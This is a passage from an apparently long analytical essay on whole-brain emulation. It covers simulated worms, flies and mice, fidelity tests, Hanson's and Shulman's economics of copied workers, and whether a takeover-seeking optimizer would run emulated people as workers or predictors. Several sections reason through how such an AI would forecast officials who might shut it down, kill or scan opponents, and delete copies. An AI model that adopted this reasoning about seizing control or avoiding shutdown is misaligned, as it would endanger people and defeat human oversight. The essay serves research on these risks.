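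In the largest test so far, which Schons describes, a simplified model on the scale of a human brain ran on about 14,000 graphics chips at 1/120 of real time, limited by the connections between chips. To reach the estimated five times human speed, a system would have to run 600 times faster than that, with more complicated neurons and not many more chips. The estimate is an engineering target that nobody has come close to reaching.

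A capable optimizer might design chips better suited to simulating brains, with memory next to each processor and shorter connections. Scenarios in which simulated people live through centuries in an afternoon require hardware of that sort. A simulated century would take at least 20 years on the hardware in the 2026 estimate.

### A body and somewhere to be

An emulated brain would be of little use without input. Zanichelli and colleagues say it needs software to turn light and sound into nerve signals, and more software to turn its output into speech or movement. It also needs the chemical signals, such as hormones, that a brain normally receives from the rest of the body.

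These signals can change behaviour a lot. Hungry flies often move to cooler places, while fed flies prefer warmth. Proteins in a male's seminal fluid make a female temporarily refuse other males and lay more eggs after mating. A fly emulation with no way to represent hunger or mating would get these behaviours wrong even if it modelled every neuron in the brain correctly.

Sandberg and Bostrom assume that an emulation needs the brain and only some parts of the body. They are probably right that nobody has to simulate every liver cell. But a human brain constantly receives signals about breathing, heartbeat, temperature and hunger, and researchers don't know which of these they could leave out or hold constant without disturbing the person. An emulation that learned normally would probably also need to sleep, because sleep helps store memories.

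Simulating a simple body and room would probably take little computing compared with simulating the brain, since one graphics chip can already run a detailed video game. An optimizer might try to save even that computing by communicating with the mind only in text, but it would still have to supply some kind of bodily signals.

### What researchers have run so far

The most advanced digital worm is BAAIWorm, which Zhao and colleagues published in 2024. It includes 136 of the worm's 300 neurons, divided into compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 kinds of ion channel. Its virtual body has 96 muscles and sends information back to the neurons as it moves. In an earlier project, OpenWorm, signals could travel from the neurons to the body but not back.

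BAAIWorm crawls in a realistic zigzag towards a chemical. When the researchers removed its synapses or gap junctions, it no longer moved forward properly, which suggests that its movement depends partly on the wiring. However, they checked only five of the neuron models directly against electrical recordings. They used a program to fit the synaptic strengths to the activity of real worms, rather than reading them from a scan. Unlike a living worm, which can learn to associate a smell with food, BAAIWorm can't learn, and it doesn't reproduce any particular worm.

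The fruit fly model is larger but much simpler. Shiu and colleagues (2024) connected more than 127,000 simulated neurons according to a map of an adult fly's brain. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which adds up its inputs, gradually loses charge and fires when it reaches a threshold. They used earlier predictions by Eckstein and colleagues of which neurotransmitter each neuron releases to decide whether it excites or inhibits its neighbours. They fitted only one number, which scales the strength of every synapse, using what was known about how flies respond to sugar.

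They tested the model mainly on feeding and on how flies groom their antennae. They activated taste neurons or silenced other cells in the simulation, then compared the results with experiments on living flies. The model was right in 91% of 164 predictions. This is striking for a model with one adjustable number, and good evidence that wiring determines much of what happens in some circuits. But the model has no gap junctions and no learning, and its neurons are silent unless something activates them. It also ignores most of the slower effects of chemicals such as dopamine.

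The company Eon Systems claims to have gone much further. Its *Brain emulation so humans can flourish in a world with superintelligence* describes a digital fly with 139,255 neurons that walks, grooms, feeds, navigates and responds to light in a simulated world. Eon says it used "no hand-coded behaviors" and no machine learning, and that it has brought a real fly's brain back.

There are good reasons to doubt that the evidence supports so much. Eon reports 91% accuracy in matching a real fly's neural responses, but that figure comes from the 2024 tests of a brain without a body, which did not measure how well the digital fly walks or navigates. The brain map also leaves out the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The cord has about 33,000 neurons and helps control the legs, so something else has to turn the brain's output into steps.

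Lifelike walking is also weak evidence that a brain emulation works. Vaxenburg and colleagues (2025) trained an ordinary artificial neural network to control a virtual fly, and it reproduced the walking and flight of real flies without copying a fly's brain. A better test of Eon's fly would be to scramble its wiring and see which behaviours disappear. To show that it had brought back an individual, Eon would also need evidence that the digital fly resembles the original more than it resembles other flies. The 2024 tests didn't measure this.

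Zebrafish models cover less of the brain. Vishwanathan and colleagues (2024) mapped about 3,000 neurons and 75,000 synapses in the part of a young fish's brain that helps to hold its eyes still. A very simple model built from this map correctly predicted how strongly different groups of neurons respond to eye position, as measured in 20 other fish. Liu and colleagues (2024) built simZFish, which has a virtual body with seven segments and uses vision to keep its place in moving water. They also put it into a swimming robot, which is a useful test of how vision controls swimming. But each unit in simZFish stands for a whole population of neurons, and the researchers worked out the connections from recordings of activity and behaviour, not from a brain scan.

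Mouse models still cover only small parts of the brain. Billeh and colleagues (2020) simulated about 52,000 neurons from the visual cortex, less than 0.1 per cent of a mouse's brain. They inferred the connections from several sets of measurements and adjusted the model until its firing resembled that of living mice. Schons says that no one has yet built a rodent body controlled by a simulated brain. Nor has anyone shown that an emulation of any animal kept a memory formed before the scan, the result that would matter most for a claim about storing or using particular people.

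### Mistakes that would be hard to notice

A few minutes of conversation with an emulated person would reveal little about whether the update rules are right, because it depends mostly on the fast dynamics and on memories already in the scan. Someone with faulty update rules might answer every question well and remember none of them the next day.

Personality could also drift if synapses changed slightly too easily or too little. The effect might resemble months on a drug that alters mood and learning. Friends might recognize the person at first, then find them irritable or reckless a few months later. In a worse case, the errors could build up until the brain entered a state that no living brain can reach, and nobody knows what that would be like.

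Memory is the easiest thing to test first. Before the scan, an examiner could collect memories the person had never written down, along with independent evidence of what happened. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood event the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent an answer. A true emulation would remember the event or say that it didn't. Living people sometimes invent memories too, so the examiner would need to know how often they do it.

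To test learning, the examiner could teach the emulation a list of words or a new skill, then test it after an hour, after a night's sleep and after several weeks. A correct emulation should forget at about the same rate as living people, since remembering everything would also suggest a fault. It should also respond normally to interference, so a simulated dose of a benzodiazepine, for example, should make it worse at forming memories.

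Animals allow stricter tests. Young zebrafish can learn to ignore a repeated alarm, and the long-term form of this learning requires them to make new proteins. A researcher could teach an emulated fish the same way, then block its simulated protein production. If the fish still remembered for as long as usual, the model would be storing the memory by the wrong mechanism.

Experiments on fruit flies could show whether an emulation preserves an individual. Even genetically identical flies differ in lasting habits, such as a tendency to turn left or right and a preference for light or dark. Researchers could measure these habits in 20 flies, scan all of them and ask someone who hadn't seen the measurements to match each emulation to its original. Guessing would match about one correctly on average. This test would apply Sandberg and Bostrom's standard that an individual emulation must resemble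 the original brain more than any other.

Testing an emulation for slow changes takes a long time. At five times human speed, a year of simulated life takes 73 days, and running more copies doesn't shorten it. An optimizer that needed only a few minutes of answers from each emulated person could skip this test and restart them before they drifted. To use an emulation for ten years, it would need either two years of testing at that speed or some other reason to trust the update rules.

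## Using emulated people as workers

An optimizer that could run emulations would have workers it could copy like any other program. The fullest accounts of what such workers might do come from Robin Hanson and Carl Shulman. Both describe markets in which emulations earn wages, but much of their reasoning also applies to an optimizer that pays no wages.

### One trained mind, copied many times

In his 1994 essay, Hanson imagines an uploaded contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her, and she accepts if she thinks the copy could earn enough for its life to be worth living. The copy already has her training, so it can start work at once, and it could borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its fees. She has the same reason to make more copies, until competition among them pushes fees down to the lowest income she would accept. Even if every other lawyer refuses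 to make copies, their fees still fall to her minimum, and copies of her end up doing much of the work.

*The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) extends this to a whole economy of emulations, or "ems". Hanson expects that once developers have scanned about 1,000 people and found about 1,000 useful adjustments to their minds, nearly all wages will fall to within about a factor of four of the cost of renting the hardware. If the hardware cost $10 an hour, an em would earn at most about $40. Talent would add little to wages. In a passage quoted on the economics site Econlib, Hanson explains that copying makes the most skilled ems as plentiful as any others, so employers would hire more lawyers and fewer janitors than they do today.

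He also argues that slavery would bring little profit in such an economy, because free ems would work for little more than the cost of their hardware. This is convincing only if wages do get close to that cost. If wages were four times the cost, an owner who paid only for hardware would keep three-quarters of what the worker earned. Wages don't matter to an optimizer that already owns everything. An hour's work takes only the resources needed to run the emulation for that long, and coercion can't reduce that amount.

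### Copies that last an hour

People get tired, bored and distracted, and they do no work while asleep. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, suggests that an operator could avoid this by regularly saving an emulation's state, finding the moment at which it works best, and starting a fresh copy from that moment for every short job. The operator deletes each copy when its job is done and reuses the hardware for the next one. If a job requires new knowledge, one copy studies the material first, and the operator saves that copy and starts the others from it. Shulman thinks this could multiply output several times for tasks that take less than about an hour.

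Hanson uses the word "spur" for a copy that starts rested and ends when its job is done. He expects spurs to do most of the work in his economy, at a half to a third of the cost of longer-lived ems. That saving is plausible, because the longer-lived ems work perhaps 12 hours a day and the hardware has to simulate their sleep and leisure for the other 12, while a spur works the whole time it runs.

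Short-lived copies would also make faulty update rules less of a problem, except in the copy that studies the material, which has to learn normally.

Shulman also proposes training experiments. An operator could put thousands or millions of copies through different courses, use the best performers as the template for the next round, and delete the rest. It could test simulated drugs or brain surgery in the same way. Most of these changes would do damage, but a few might make better workers. Running a million copies at once looks unrealistic on present hardware, because at 20,000 chips each they would need 20 billion chips, about 500 times the forecast world supply at the end of 2026.

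Most people would object to being deleted, and Shulman expects competition to favour groups of copies that don't. He calls these groups superorganisms, because their members would sacrifice themselves for a shared aim much as worker ants do. Hanson disagrees in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, because he thinks ordinary contracts would achieve most of the same gains. An em could agree to the terms of a copy's life, including when it ends, before making the copy. He adds that there may be no easy way to merge what copies learn while adapting to different tasks into one mind, so an employer that relies on short-lived copies of a single em may lose a good deal of innovation.

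An optimizer could delete copies without a contract or their consent, but it would lose whatever they had learned. It would also have a practical reason to prefer willing workers, because an unwilling one might do the job badly on purpose. Whether deleting copies would wrong them is a separate question.

### Who would be copied

Hanson expects most wages to go to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. He describes them as able, conscientious and agreeable workaholics who still marry, make friends and practise religions. The economist Bryan Caplan (Econlib, 2016) asks why employers wouldn't choose the most "robot-like" people instead, "humble workaholics with minimal personal life". If they did, he says, most of the social detail Hanson predicts would be roughly the opposite of what happened. Caplan's objection seems even stronger when the employer is an optimizer, which would put no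 value on a worker's private life unless it improved the work.

People who prioritize safety might pick someone similar. In *Uploading Brain into Computer*, Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018) ask whom to upload first, given that the upload might become extremely powerful. They want a volunteer who is passive, averse to conflict and competent in research.

If Hanson is right that 1,000 people would supply most of the labour, an optimizer looking for workers would scan about one person in eight million. He concedes that many copies of the same person would think too much alike for some creative work, so the optimizer might scan a few more people for variety, but it would have no reason to scan everyone.

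### Whether emulation comes first

All of this depends on a condition from Hanson's 1994 essay: emulation must arrive before other AI that can do the same jobs. *The Age of Em* assumes that other AI will be less than halfway to human level when the first ems appear. In a talk about the book, Hanson said he had asked researchers with at least 20 years in AI how far their field had come in that time. They typically said 5 to 10% of the way to human ability, with no noticeable acceleration. At that rate, getting all the way to human ability would take two to four centuries.

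AI progress since then has been much faster. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, an AI system passed the bar exam in March 2023, others reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2024 and gold a year later, and in 2025 AI systems helped write new mathematical proofs. Passing an exam is easier than doing a job, so these milestones don't prove that AI can replace every worker. But brain emulation has moved far more slowly, and researchers still don't have a complete digital worm. Hanson's scenario needs emulation to arrive before human-level AI, which now looks unlikely.

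This doesn't refute Hanson's economics, because he has always stated the condition. In MIT IDE's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, he says the book describes a world in which ems are "the first kind of cheap human level AI".

The premise seemed reasonable in 1994 partly because Hanson compared copying a brain with only one alternative, having programmers work out how intelligence works and program it themselves. Engineers now build language models by training a large network on enormous amounts of text, and the network acquires abilities that nobody programmed or fully understands. Copying a brain is therefore no longer the only way to get a capable mind without first understanding how minds work.

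### The price of an hour's work

The central estimate is that an emulation needs 20,000 H100-class chips. At a rental price of $2 per chip per hour, it costs $40,000 an hour to run. That is the cost of an hour of work at human speed, but an emulation running five times faster does five hours of work in the same time, at $8,000 each. Running faster saves money because the emulation needs all 20,000 chips to hold its synapses in memory, whatever its speed.

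Even these figures hold only if the emulation works all the time, as a spur would. One that worked 12 hours a day would cost twice as much per hour of work. A senior professional costs about $200 an hour, so an emulated one would be 40 to 200 times as expensive.

Copying makes scanning and training cheap per hour of work. Suppose a scan costs $4 billion and the emulation trains for ten years of its own time. At five times human speed, the training takes two years and costs about $700 million. If copies then do 100 million hours of work, the scan adds $40 to the cost of each hour and the training adds $7, while nearly all the cost comes from running the copies.

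At these prices, the competition in Hanson's story would never start. Wages can fall towards the cost of hardware only when hardware costs less than living workers. An employer would hire a living lawyer rather than pay $8,000 an hour for a copied one.

An optimizer that made its own chips could pay much less than the rental price. But it could run other programs on the same chips, so cheaper chips would make both those programs and emulated people cheaper to run. The choice between them would depend on how many chips each needs.

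### How much of the brain the work needs

In 1994 Hanson assumed a far smaller computer, with 10^15 instructions a second and 10^15 bits of fast memory for each brain. Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts and compared four methods of estimation for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 operations a second would be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. An H100 does about 67 trillion operations a second on brain-like problems, so reaching 10^15 would take 15 chips, which together cost $30 an hour.

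| What the computer has to do | Chips | Cost per hour at human speed |
|---|---|---|
| Match the brain's performance (Carlsmith) | 15 | $30 |
| Run a brain on Hanson's 1994 figures | 1,600 | $3,100 |
| Simulate detailed neurons, with many weak synapses deleted | 20,000 | $40,000 |
| Simulate detailed neurons and keep every synapse | 40,000 | $80,000 |
| Track proteins and gene activity, at 10^33 operations a second | 1.5 × 10^19 | $3 × 10^19 |

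Emulated labour could therefore be a bargain or absurdly expensive, depending on how much detail the emulation needs. But the first row is Carlsmith's estimate of the computing needed to match what the brain can do by any method, not specifically by emulation.

Fifteen H100s hold 1.2 terabytes, or about one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain. A program that small might do a lawyer's job, but it couldn't contain a record of one lawyer's synapses. Hanson's 1994 figure of 10^15 bits has a similar problem. It would fill about 1,600 H100s but leave only six bits per synapse, and identifying the neuron at the other end takes up to 37. Engineers could shorten those labels, because many synapses join nearby neurons, but they would also have to store each synapse's strength.

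An emulation running at five times human speed would have to fit on 500 chips to match the cost of the $200-an-hour professional. That allows about two bits of memory per synapse. Hanson expects engineers to build hardware specially for emulations, and chips with much more memory would help. But the calculations alone would need about 5,000 H100s, or $10,000 an hour, at human speed. Emulated workers could compete with living ones only if special hardware also made the calculations far cheaper, or if a much simpler model of the brain turned out to be good enough.

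### What the same chips could do instead

The largest AI models of 2026 cost roughly $10 to $30 per million tokens of output, where a token is a word or part of one. A 2,000-word memo is about 3,000 tokens, so it costs between 3 and 9 cents. The same memo would cost between $24,000 and $120,000 if an emulated person took three hours to write it.

That comparison understates the AI's cost, because models often produce long reasoning and several drafts before a final answer. But even if the model wrote a thousand times as much text as the final memo contains, the memo would cost only $30 to $90.

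A leading model needs perhaps 8 to 16 H100s for each running copy, about the same as Carlsmith's estimate for the brain. The 20,000 chips that run one emulated person could therefore run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of the model. If the emulation runs at five times human speed, it is the better use of the chips only if each hour of work it experiences is worth more than an hour's work from at least 250 copies. That might be true of a job that no number of copies could do.

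### When an optimizer would still want a human worker

An optimizer would be most likely to need human labour while it was still worse than people at some important task. In Hanson's model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, better machines at first raise human wages, because people do the jobs that machines can't and each of those jobs supports more production. Wages fall later, when machines take over the remaining jobs. If an optimizer could do every step in a factory except one, and the factory stopped without that step, $40,000 an hour might be a reasonable price for human labour on it.

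But at that stage the agent could probably hire living people to do the work for $200 an hour. It would need an emulation only if living people were too slow or too hard to control, or if it had already killed them. It would also have to be able to scan a brain and discover the update rules while still lacking a skill that the brain has.

Hanson's comparison with porting software is a good reply. Copying a skill doesn't require understanding it, so an agent that is superb at microscopy and chemistry might be able to scan, say, a mathematician who does original work, and still be unable to build one. Training on text might never give it that ability, because people don't write down everything they do when they think. A brain that already has the ability would then be valuable however inefficiently it ran. Nothing known about AI rules this out, and it is the best argument for emulated labour.

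Even then, the optimizer might not need emulated workers for long. It could record the emulated mathematician's neurons at work and train a smaller network to reproduce the results, a process called distillation. This would probably work best for skills that take a few seconds to exercise. To capture how someone develops an idea over several years, the optimizer might have to run that person for several years, perhaps many times over. If the smaller network worked, the optimizer would have no further use for the original as a worker.

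Some tasks need a particular person by definition. Another agent might refuse a settlement unless a certain judge had considered it, or might want a new work by a certain composer and check that the composer had written it. A better judge or a more gifted composer wouldn't do, and neither would an imitation that the other agent could detect. Running the judge at human speed for a week on 20,000 chips would cost about $6.7 million, plus the scan. The optimizer would pay that if the settlement was worth more, but it would need only that judge, and only for that case.

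## Using simulated people as a source of information

At $40,000 an hour, an emulated person is an expensive worker, because an optimizer has to pay for every hour of labour. As a witness or an experimental subject, the same person might need to run for only a few minutes, and the optimizer can keep the information without paying for it again.

A fact is useful to an optimizer only if it could change what the optimizer does. Suppose, with invented figures, that the paperclip machine owns a factory and estimates a 30% chance that people will attack it. It would lose 100 clips in an attack, and posting guards who would certainly stop one would use up 10. Without more information, the machine should post the guards and lose 10 clips. If it could predict attacks perfectly, it would need guards only 30% of the time and lose 3 clips on average, so perfect forecasts would save it an average of 7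 clips.

With a predictive model that uses few resources and is right 90% of the time, whether or not an attack is coming, the machine would post guards in 34% of cases and suffer an unexpected attack in 3%, for an average loss of 6.4 clips. A perfect emulation could save only another 3.4 clips, so it is worth running only if the extra resources it uses are worth less than that. Neither kind of forecast is useful once nobody is left who could attack the factory.

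### People who could still interfere

An agent trying to take control of the world needs to know which officials might shut it down, who would take a bribe and how soldiers would respond to an order. This information is nearly worthless once the agent has control. The paperclip machine in the thought experiment has already taken control, so it doesn't need the information.

Emulation is also badly suited to forecasting opponents, because killing a general to scan her brain removes her as an opponent. Her emulation might help to predict her colleagues, but the scan would probably take too long to be useful. To forecast living opponents, the agent would have to model them without scanning their brains.

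Researchers already build crude models of this sort. *A Persona-based Rate Action Index* (2026) represents each member of the committee that sets US interest rates as a separate persona in a language model, combines their inferred positions and compares the result with the committee's real decisions. *CFOs Meet LLMs* (2026) tries to predict how company finance chiefs will answer a survey. The predictions improved when the model had an executive's answers to earlier surveys, and they were weak for first-time participants. An optimizer would have the same trouble with anyone who left few records, including people in hiding, whom it couldn't scan without catching them first.

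### What one person knows

Some information exists in only one brain, such as a password, the location of a buried box, or the trick that keeps an old machine running. The optimizer has no use for a password once it controls the system the password protects, and a trick of the trade is useful only until it finds a better method, which may not take long for an agent that can run a planet's industry. Childhood memories are irreplaceable, but they seem unlikely to help the optimizer make more paperclips.

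To recover what a scanned person knows, the optimizer would probably have to run the emulation and question it, restarting it after each failed attempt. Simulating the brain's fast dynamics would be enough for this if the scan had preserved the person's memories.

Interviewing living people is far cheaper than emulating them. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, paid each participant $60 for a two-hour interview and a set of surveys and experiments. At that price, interviewing everyone on Earth would cost about $490 billion, while running everyone's emulation for one hour at $40,000 each would cost about $330 trillion, plus the scans. Interviews would miss some secrets because people lie and leave things out, but most of what any one person knows is also known to others or written down. The optimizer could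 emulate only the few people who withheld information it wanted.

### What people value

The paperclip machine doesn't use human values as a guide to anything. Knowing them would help it persuade or threaten people, but only while people could still help or hinder it.

However, an optimizer's goal might refer to human judgement. For example, someone could build a machine to bring about whatever a certain person would approve of after long thought. The machine would need to predict that person's judgement for every new decision, so information about it would never lose its value. The machine could therefore have a permanent reason to keep a copy of at least one human mind.

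### What other civilizations might be like

In 2012 a post on LessWrong asked readers for examples of the claim that AIs will need humans. Tim Tyler replied with an argument he believed himself. He expected many superintelligences to study their own origins, preserve their history and run simulations of it, because they might one day meet aliens. Humanity is the only known case of a species that evolved, formed a civilization and built thinking machines. An agent that understood how this happened could make better guesses about what other planets produce. Tyler thought the argument applied even to a machine that wanted only gold atoms, though he didn't claim it applied to every superintelligence.

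This motive could last much longer than the others. Tyler suggested that people might remain worth studying for billions of years, since aliens could threaten the agent's survival and lost history can't be replaced. A paperclip machine that lost a war with another machine would lose all its future paperclips, so even slightly better odds of winning could justify some research.

Other readers doubted that the research would need many people or go on for long. One replied that a single generation would supply more than enough data. Another expected each round of study to reveal less than the last, so that the work would use only a tiny part of the agent's resources, and noted that this motive would give the agent no reason to provide its subjects with long or pleasant lives. A third pointed out that studying people would have to be not just useful but a better use of resources than studying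 other AIs, animals or organisms made for the purpose.

*Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, a web page that accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar reply. It argues that for almost anything an AI might value, the most interesting minds to study would not be human. An AI that did want a historical record could preserve people's brains or store a file of how their atoms were arranged.

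The reply about one generation is convincing for questions about people in general. If half of all people would do something, a random sample of 1,000 gives the proportion to within about 3 percentage points. A sample of a million gives it to within 0.1 points, so scanning the other eight billion would barely improve the estimate.

Records are less useful for finding out why history went as it did, because it happened only once. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, the philosopher Preston Greene explains that a realistic simulation would let researchers change the starting conditions, see what would have happened instead, and tell causes apart from mere correlations. An optimizer might want to know whether a civilization without coal would ever build AI, or whether a less aggressive species would build a different kind. This is a better argument for simulating people than the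 wish to preserve history. But altered histories don't need the real inhabitants of Earth, and a few thousand scans might be enough to populate them.

In such an experiment, simulating a million people for a thousand years would occupy 20 billion chips for two centuries, even at five times human speed. This would produce one history, but estimating how often something happens requires many. An emulated human population also could not show how an alien species would behave if its brains were very different from ours.

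The optimizer would probably worry more about alien machines than about their makers, and it could study machines by building some. But a machine's goals may depend on who made it and how. If the optimizer wanted to understand that connection, its own builders might be the most useful people to keep.

Arbital's online encyclopedia entry *Mindcrime* gives further reasons why an advanced agent might model other civilizations in detail. The agent might suspect that aliens are hiding nearby, or that its own world is a simulation run by someone else. Neither suspicion would give it a reason to scan everyone on Earth.

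*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, a forum post, claims that technologically mature superintelligences have no instrumental use for humanity's future. Tyler could accept this and still be right about the usefulness of humanity's past. An agent could study a dead civilization from records and a sample of preserved brains, using very few of its resources.

### How well cheap models predict people

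For many of these purposes, the optimizer needs to predict what people would say or do. Researchers have begun to measure how well language models can do this, often with "digital twins". To make one, they give a model information about a particular person and ask it to answer as that person would.

Park and colleagues first released their study in 2024 and have since repeated it with Claude Opus 5.5, a model from 2026. An AI interviewed 1,052 American adults about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The participants then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. The researchers gave the model different parts of this information and tested it on answers it hadn't seen. They removed test questions that overlapped closely with the interview.

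On the General Social Survey, a prediction counted as correct if the model picked the same option as the person. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the participants retook the survey two weeks later.

| Source of the answer | Matches the person's first answer | As a share of the person's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% | 75% |
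| Opus, given age, sex, politics and similar facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Opus, given the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Opus, given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| A smaller model, given the same and trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 95% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

Researchers often report the figure in the last column, which makes the models look better than they are, because giving everybody the most common answer scores 75% without telling any two people apart. Still, the best model comes close to what an emulation could do here. An emulated person who answered once would probably match the original's answers about as often as the original repeats them two weeks later, which is roughly four points more often than the trained model does.

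The first hour spent learning about somebody seems to be much more useful than the tenth. When the researchers randomly deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, which preserved about three-quarters of the improvement over using only basic facts.

The models did much worse when money was at stake. In the economic games, Park and colleagues put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured how far each prediction was from the actual choice. Opus was off by 0.27 on average when it had only basic facts and by 0.29 when it had the interview and surveys. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and people's own choices differed from their earlier ones by 0.21. The model tended to predict more rational choices than people made. This is a serious failure, because an optimizer would usually care more about what people do than about what they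 tell an interviewer.

The largest test of digital twins was less encouraging. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) built twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then asked the people and their twins the same questions in 19 new studies. They compared 164 outcomes, from trust in hiring algorithms to willingness to share a news article. If a person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 6, the twin was off by one-sixth of the scale and scored 0.833.

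The twins scored 0.748 on average. The same language model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts about the person and 0.734 with no information about them, while random answers scored 0.629. The 500 answers therefore made almost no difference to this score. They helped more with telling people apart. The correlation between twins and people, which measures whether the twins of high scorers also score high, rose from 0.15 with demographic facts to a still weak 0.20 with all 500 answers.

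The same kind of twins had looked much better in an earlier test. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports their accuracy in that test as 71.7%, or about 88% of people's own consistency, although they reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects. The difference shows that results depend heavily on the questions and the scoring method. Many of Peng and colleagues' questions concerned new situations. In Park and colleagues' study, the answers to about four in ten survey questions could be inferred from the interviews, and the answers to another one in ten were stated outright. Park and colleagues also used a much newer model.

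Peng and colleagues found signs that the twins were partly repeating published psychology. People tend to stick with an option already selected for them. The twins showed this tendency strongly in a famous experiment but not in a new one designed to test it. They also answered factual questions too well, and their answers varied less than people's in 94% of outcomes.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality tests. In many cases the models stayed close to the average person, so their errors were small even though they didn't capture the individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

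Some of these faults come from how a model uses its information. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) describes a program that learned which of a person's survey answers helped predict their responses to product prices. Giving a small language model these answers instead of the full survey raised its accuracy from 57.3% to 62.3% in one round and from 55.8% to 62.6% in another. Training a model to be a helpful assistant may also make it worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) cites a study in which this training made several families of models behave less like humans. An optimizer could probably correct both faults without scanning anyone.

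Another approach is to train a model directly on human behaviour. In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a language model with 70 billion parameters on data from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. They trained on data from 90% of the participants and tested on the rest. The training took about five days on one chip.

Each model's score is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the choice a person actually made, averaged over all choices, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, which corresponds to a typical probability of 64%, and specialized psychological models scored 0.56, or 57%. Centaur also did better than the language model it was built from on a familiar task with a new story, a task with an extra option, and a set of logic problems unlike anything in its training.

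Centaur's typical probability of 64% is good for one choice, but the probability of a whole sequence falls quickly as the sequence gets longer. Centaur would assign a typical run of ten choices a probability of about 1.2%, and the specialized models would assign it 0.4%.

Critics have questioned how far Centaur's abilities extend. It is normally given a person's real earlier choices before it predicts the next one. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that when Centaur had to produce a whole series of choices itself, it did not explore more when it had more turns left, although people do. Binz and colleagues had reported human-like exploration on the same task, so this result is in dispute. Centaur also did worse than a specialized model on a card-sorting test outside its training, where it kept following rules that no longer applied.

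*Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur models behaviour without modelling thought, and could fit almost any data that contained regular patterns. This alone wouldn't matter to an optimizer that wanted forecasts. But there is no particular reason to expect a model that has learned only the patterns to stay accurate when circumstances change, whereas an emulation might.

### Many possible people instead of one

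One run of an emulation shows what one brain would do from one exact starting state with one exact set of inputs. A forecaster rarely knows either. Suppose the optimizer wants to know whether an engineer will notice a fault. The answer might depend on how well she slept, what a colleague told her that morning and whether her phone rings. Twenty such unknowns with two possibilities each make about a million combinations, and one run of her emulation covers only one.

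Arbital suggests that an efficient model would instead assign probabilities to the possibilities and might never consider "one exact, specific human in toto". For the engineer, the optimizer could estimate how often people with her training miss faults, then adjust for tiredness and interruptions. This would give the probability that she misses a fault without simulating her.

An optimizing agent could also estimate the probability by running an emulation of the person many times with different starting conditions. A thousand ten-minute conversations would cost about $1.3 million at $8,000 per hour of experience, and would give the probability to within about 3 percentage points. Narrowing the margin to 0.3 points would take a hundred times as many runs and cost about $130 million.

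By contrast, *AI Needs Us?*, another forum post, argues that people and their societies are so complex that predicting them would require a simulation on the scale of reality itself. This may be true of predicting exactly what everyone will do, but it doesn't follow that a useful forecast needs such a simulation. A weather forecaster can give a chance of rain without following every molecule of air. If brains behave chaotically, even the full simulation will eventually go wrong unless its starting state is exactly right.

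Running a low-compute model of people more times does not remove its biases. If a language model portrays people as too rational, the average of a million of its answers will also be too rational. A correct emulation would not have this bias. The optimizer could put a sample of questions to a few hundred emulated people, use their answers to measure the low-compute model's errors, and correct for them. Bostrom's scenario in which a machine runs psychology experiments on simulated people makes most sense as this kind of calibration, which needs few people for a short time. While people are still alive, though, the optimizer could test them instead with far fewer resources.

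Arbital also concedes that with unlimited computing power, the best models of people would almost certainly involve simulating many possible versions of them. Nobody knows how close a superintelligence would come to having unlimited computing power. The paperclip machine would still have to choose between more accurate forecasts and more clips.

### When the optimizer might have to run someone

An emulation is most likely to provide new information about situations that no person has faced. If the optimizer wanted to know how people would behave after a century in complete darkness, or with a sense that no human has, it could learn little from records of human behavior. An emulation could show how they would respond, but only if it reproduced the brain's mechanisms correctly, including those that matter only under unusual conditions.

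Long reflection is a harder case. Arbital considers asking an AI what people would say about consciousness if they had a thousand years to think, and warns that answering could lead the AI to run models detailed enough to be people. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in the comments. He thought an AI could learn to predict Yudkowsky's judgements well enough without a literal simulation of him. He argued that even a basic grasp of Yudkowsky's views would rule out the worst mistakes, and that the AI could ask a human about doubtful cases.

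Yudkowsky replied that an AI could have many recordings of his opinions and still be confused about how to apply them to computer programs. He suspected that training an AI to answer deep philosophical questions might easily involve simulating trillions of versions of him.

They disagree about whether someone can predict the conclusion of a long line of thought without going through most of the steps. Existing tests provide little evidence on this, because surveys mostly ask for opinions that people already hold. A better test would be to ask people a difficult question they had never considered, and have a model predict both their first answers and their answers after a year of thought. If the model predicted the first answers well but not the final ones, Yudkowsky's view would look more plausible.

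Running someone for the full thousand years might not settle the question either, and at five times human speed it would take 200 years and cost about $70 billion. No human brain has ever worked for a thousand years, so nobody could check whether small errors in the emulation's update rules had gradually made it think differently than the original would have.

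## Keeping people in storage to trade or to threaten

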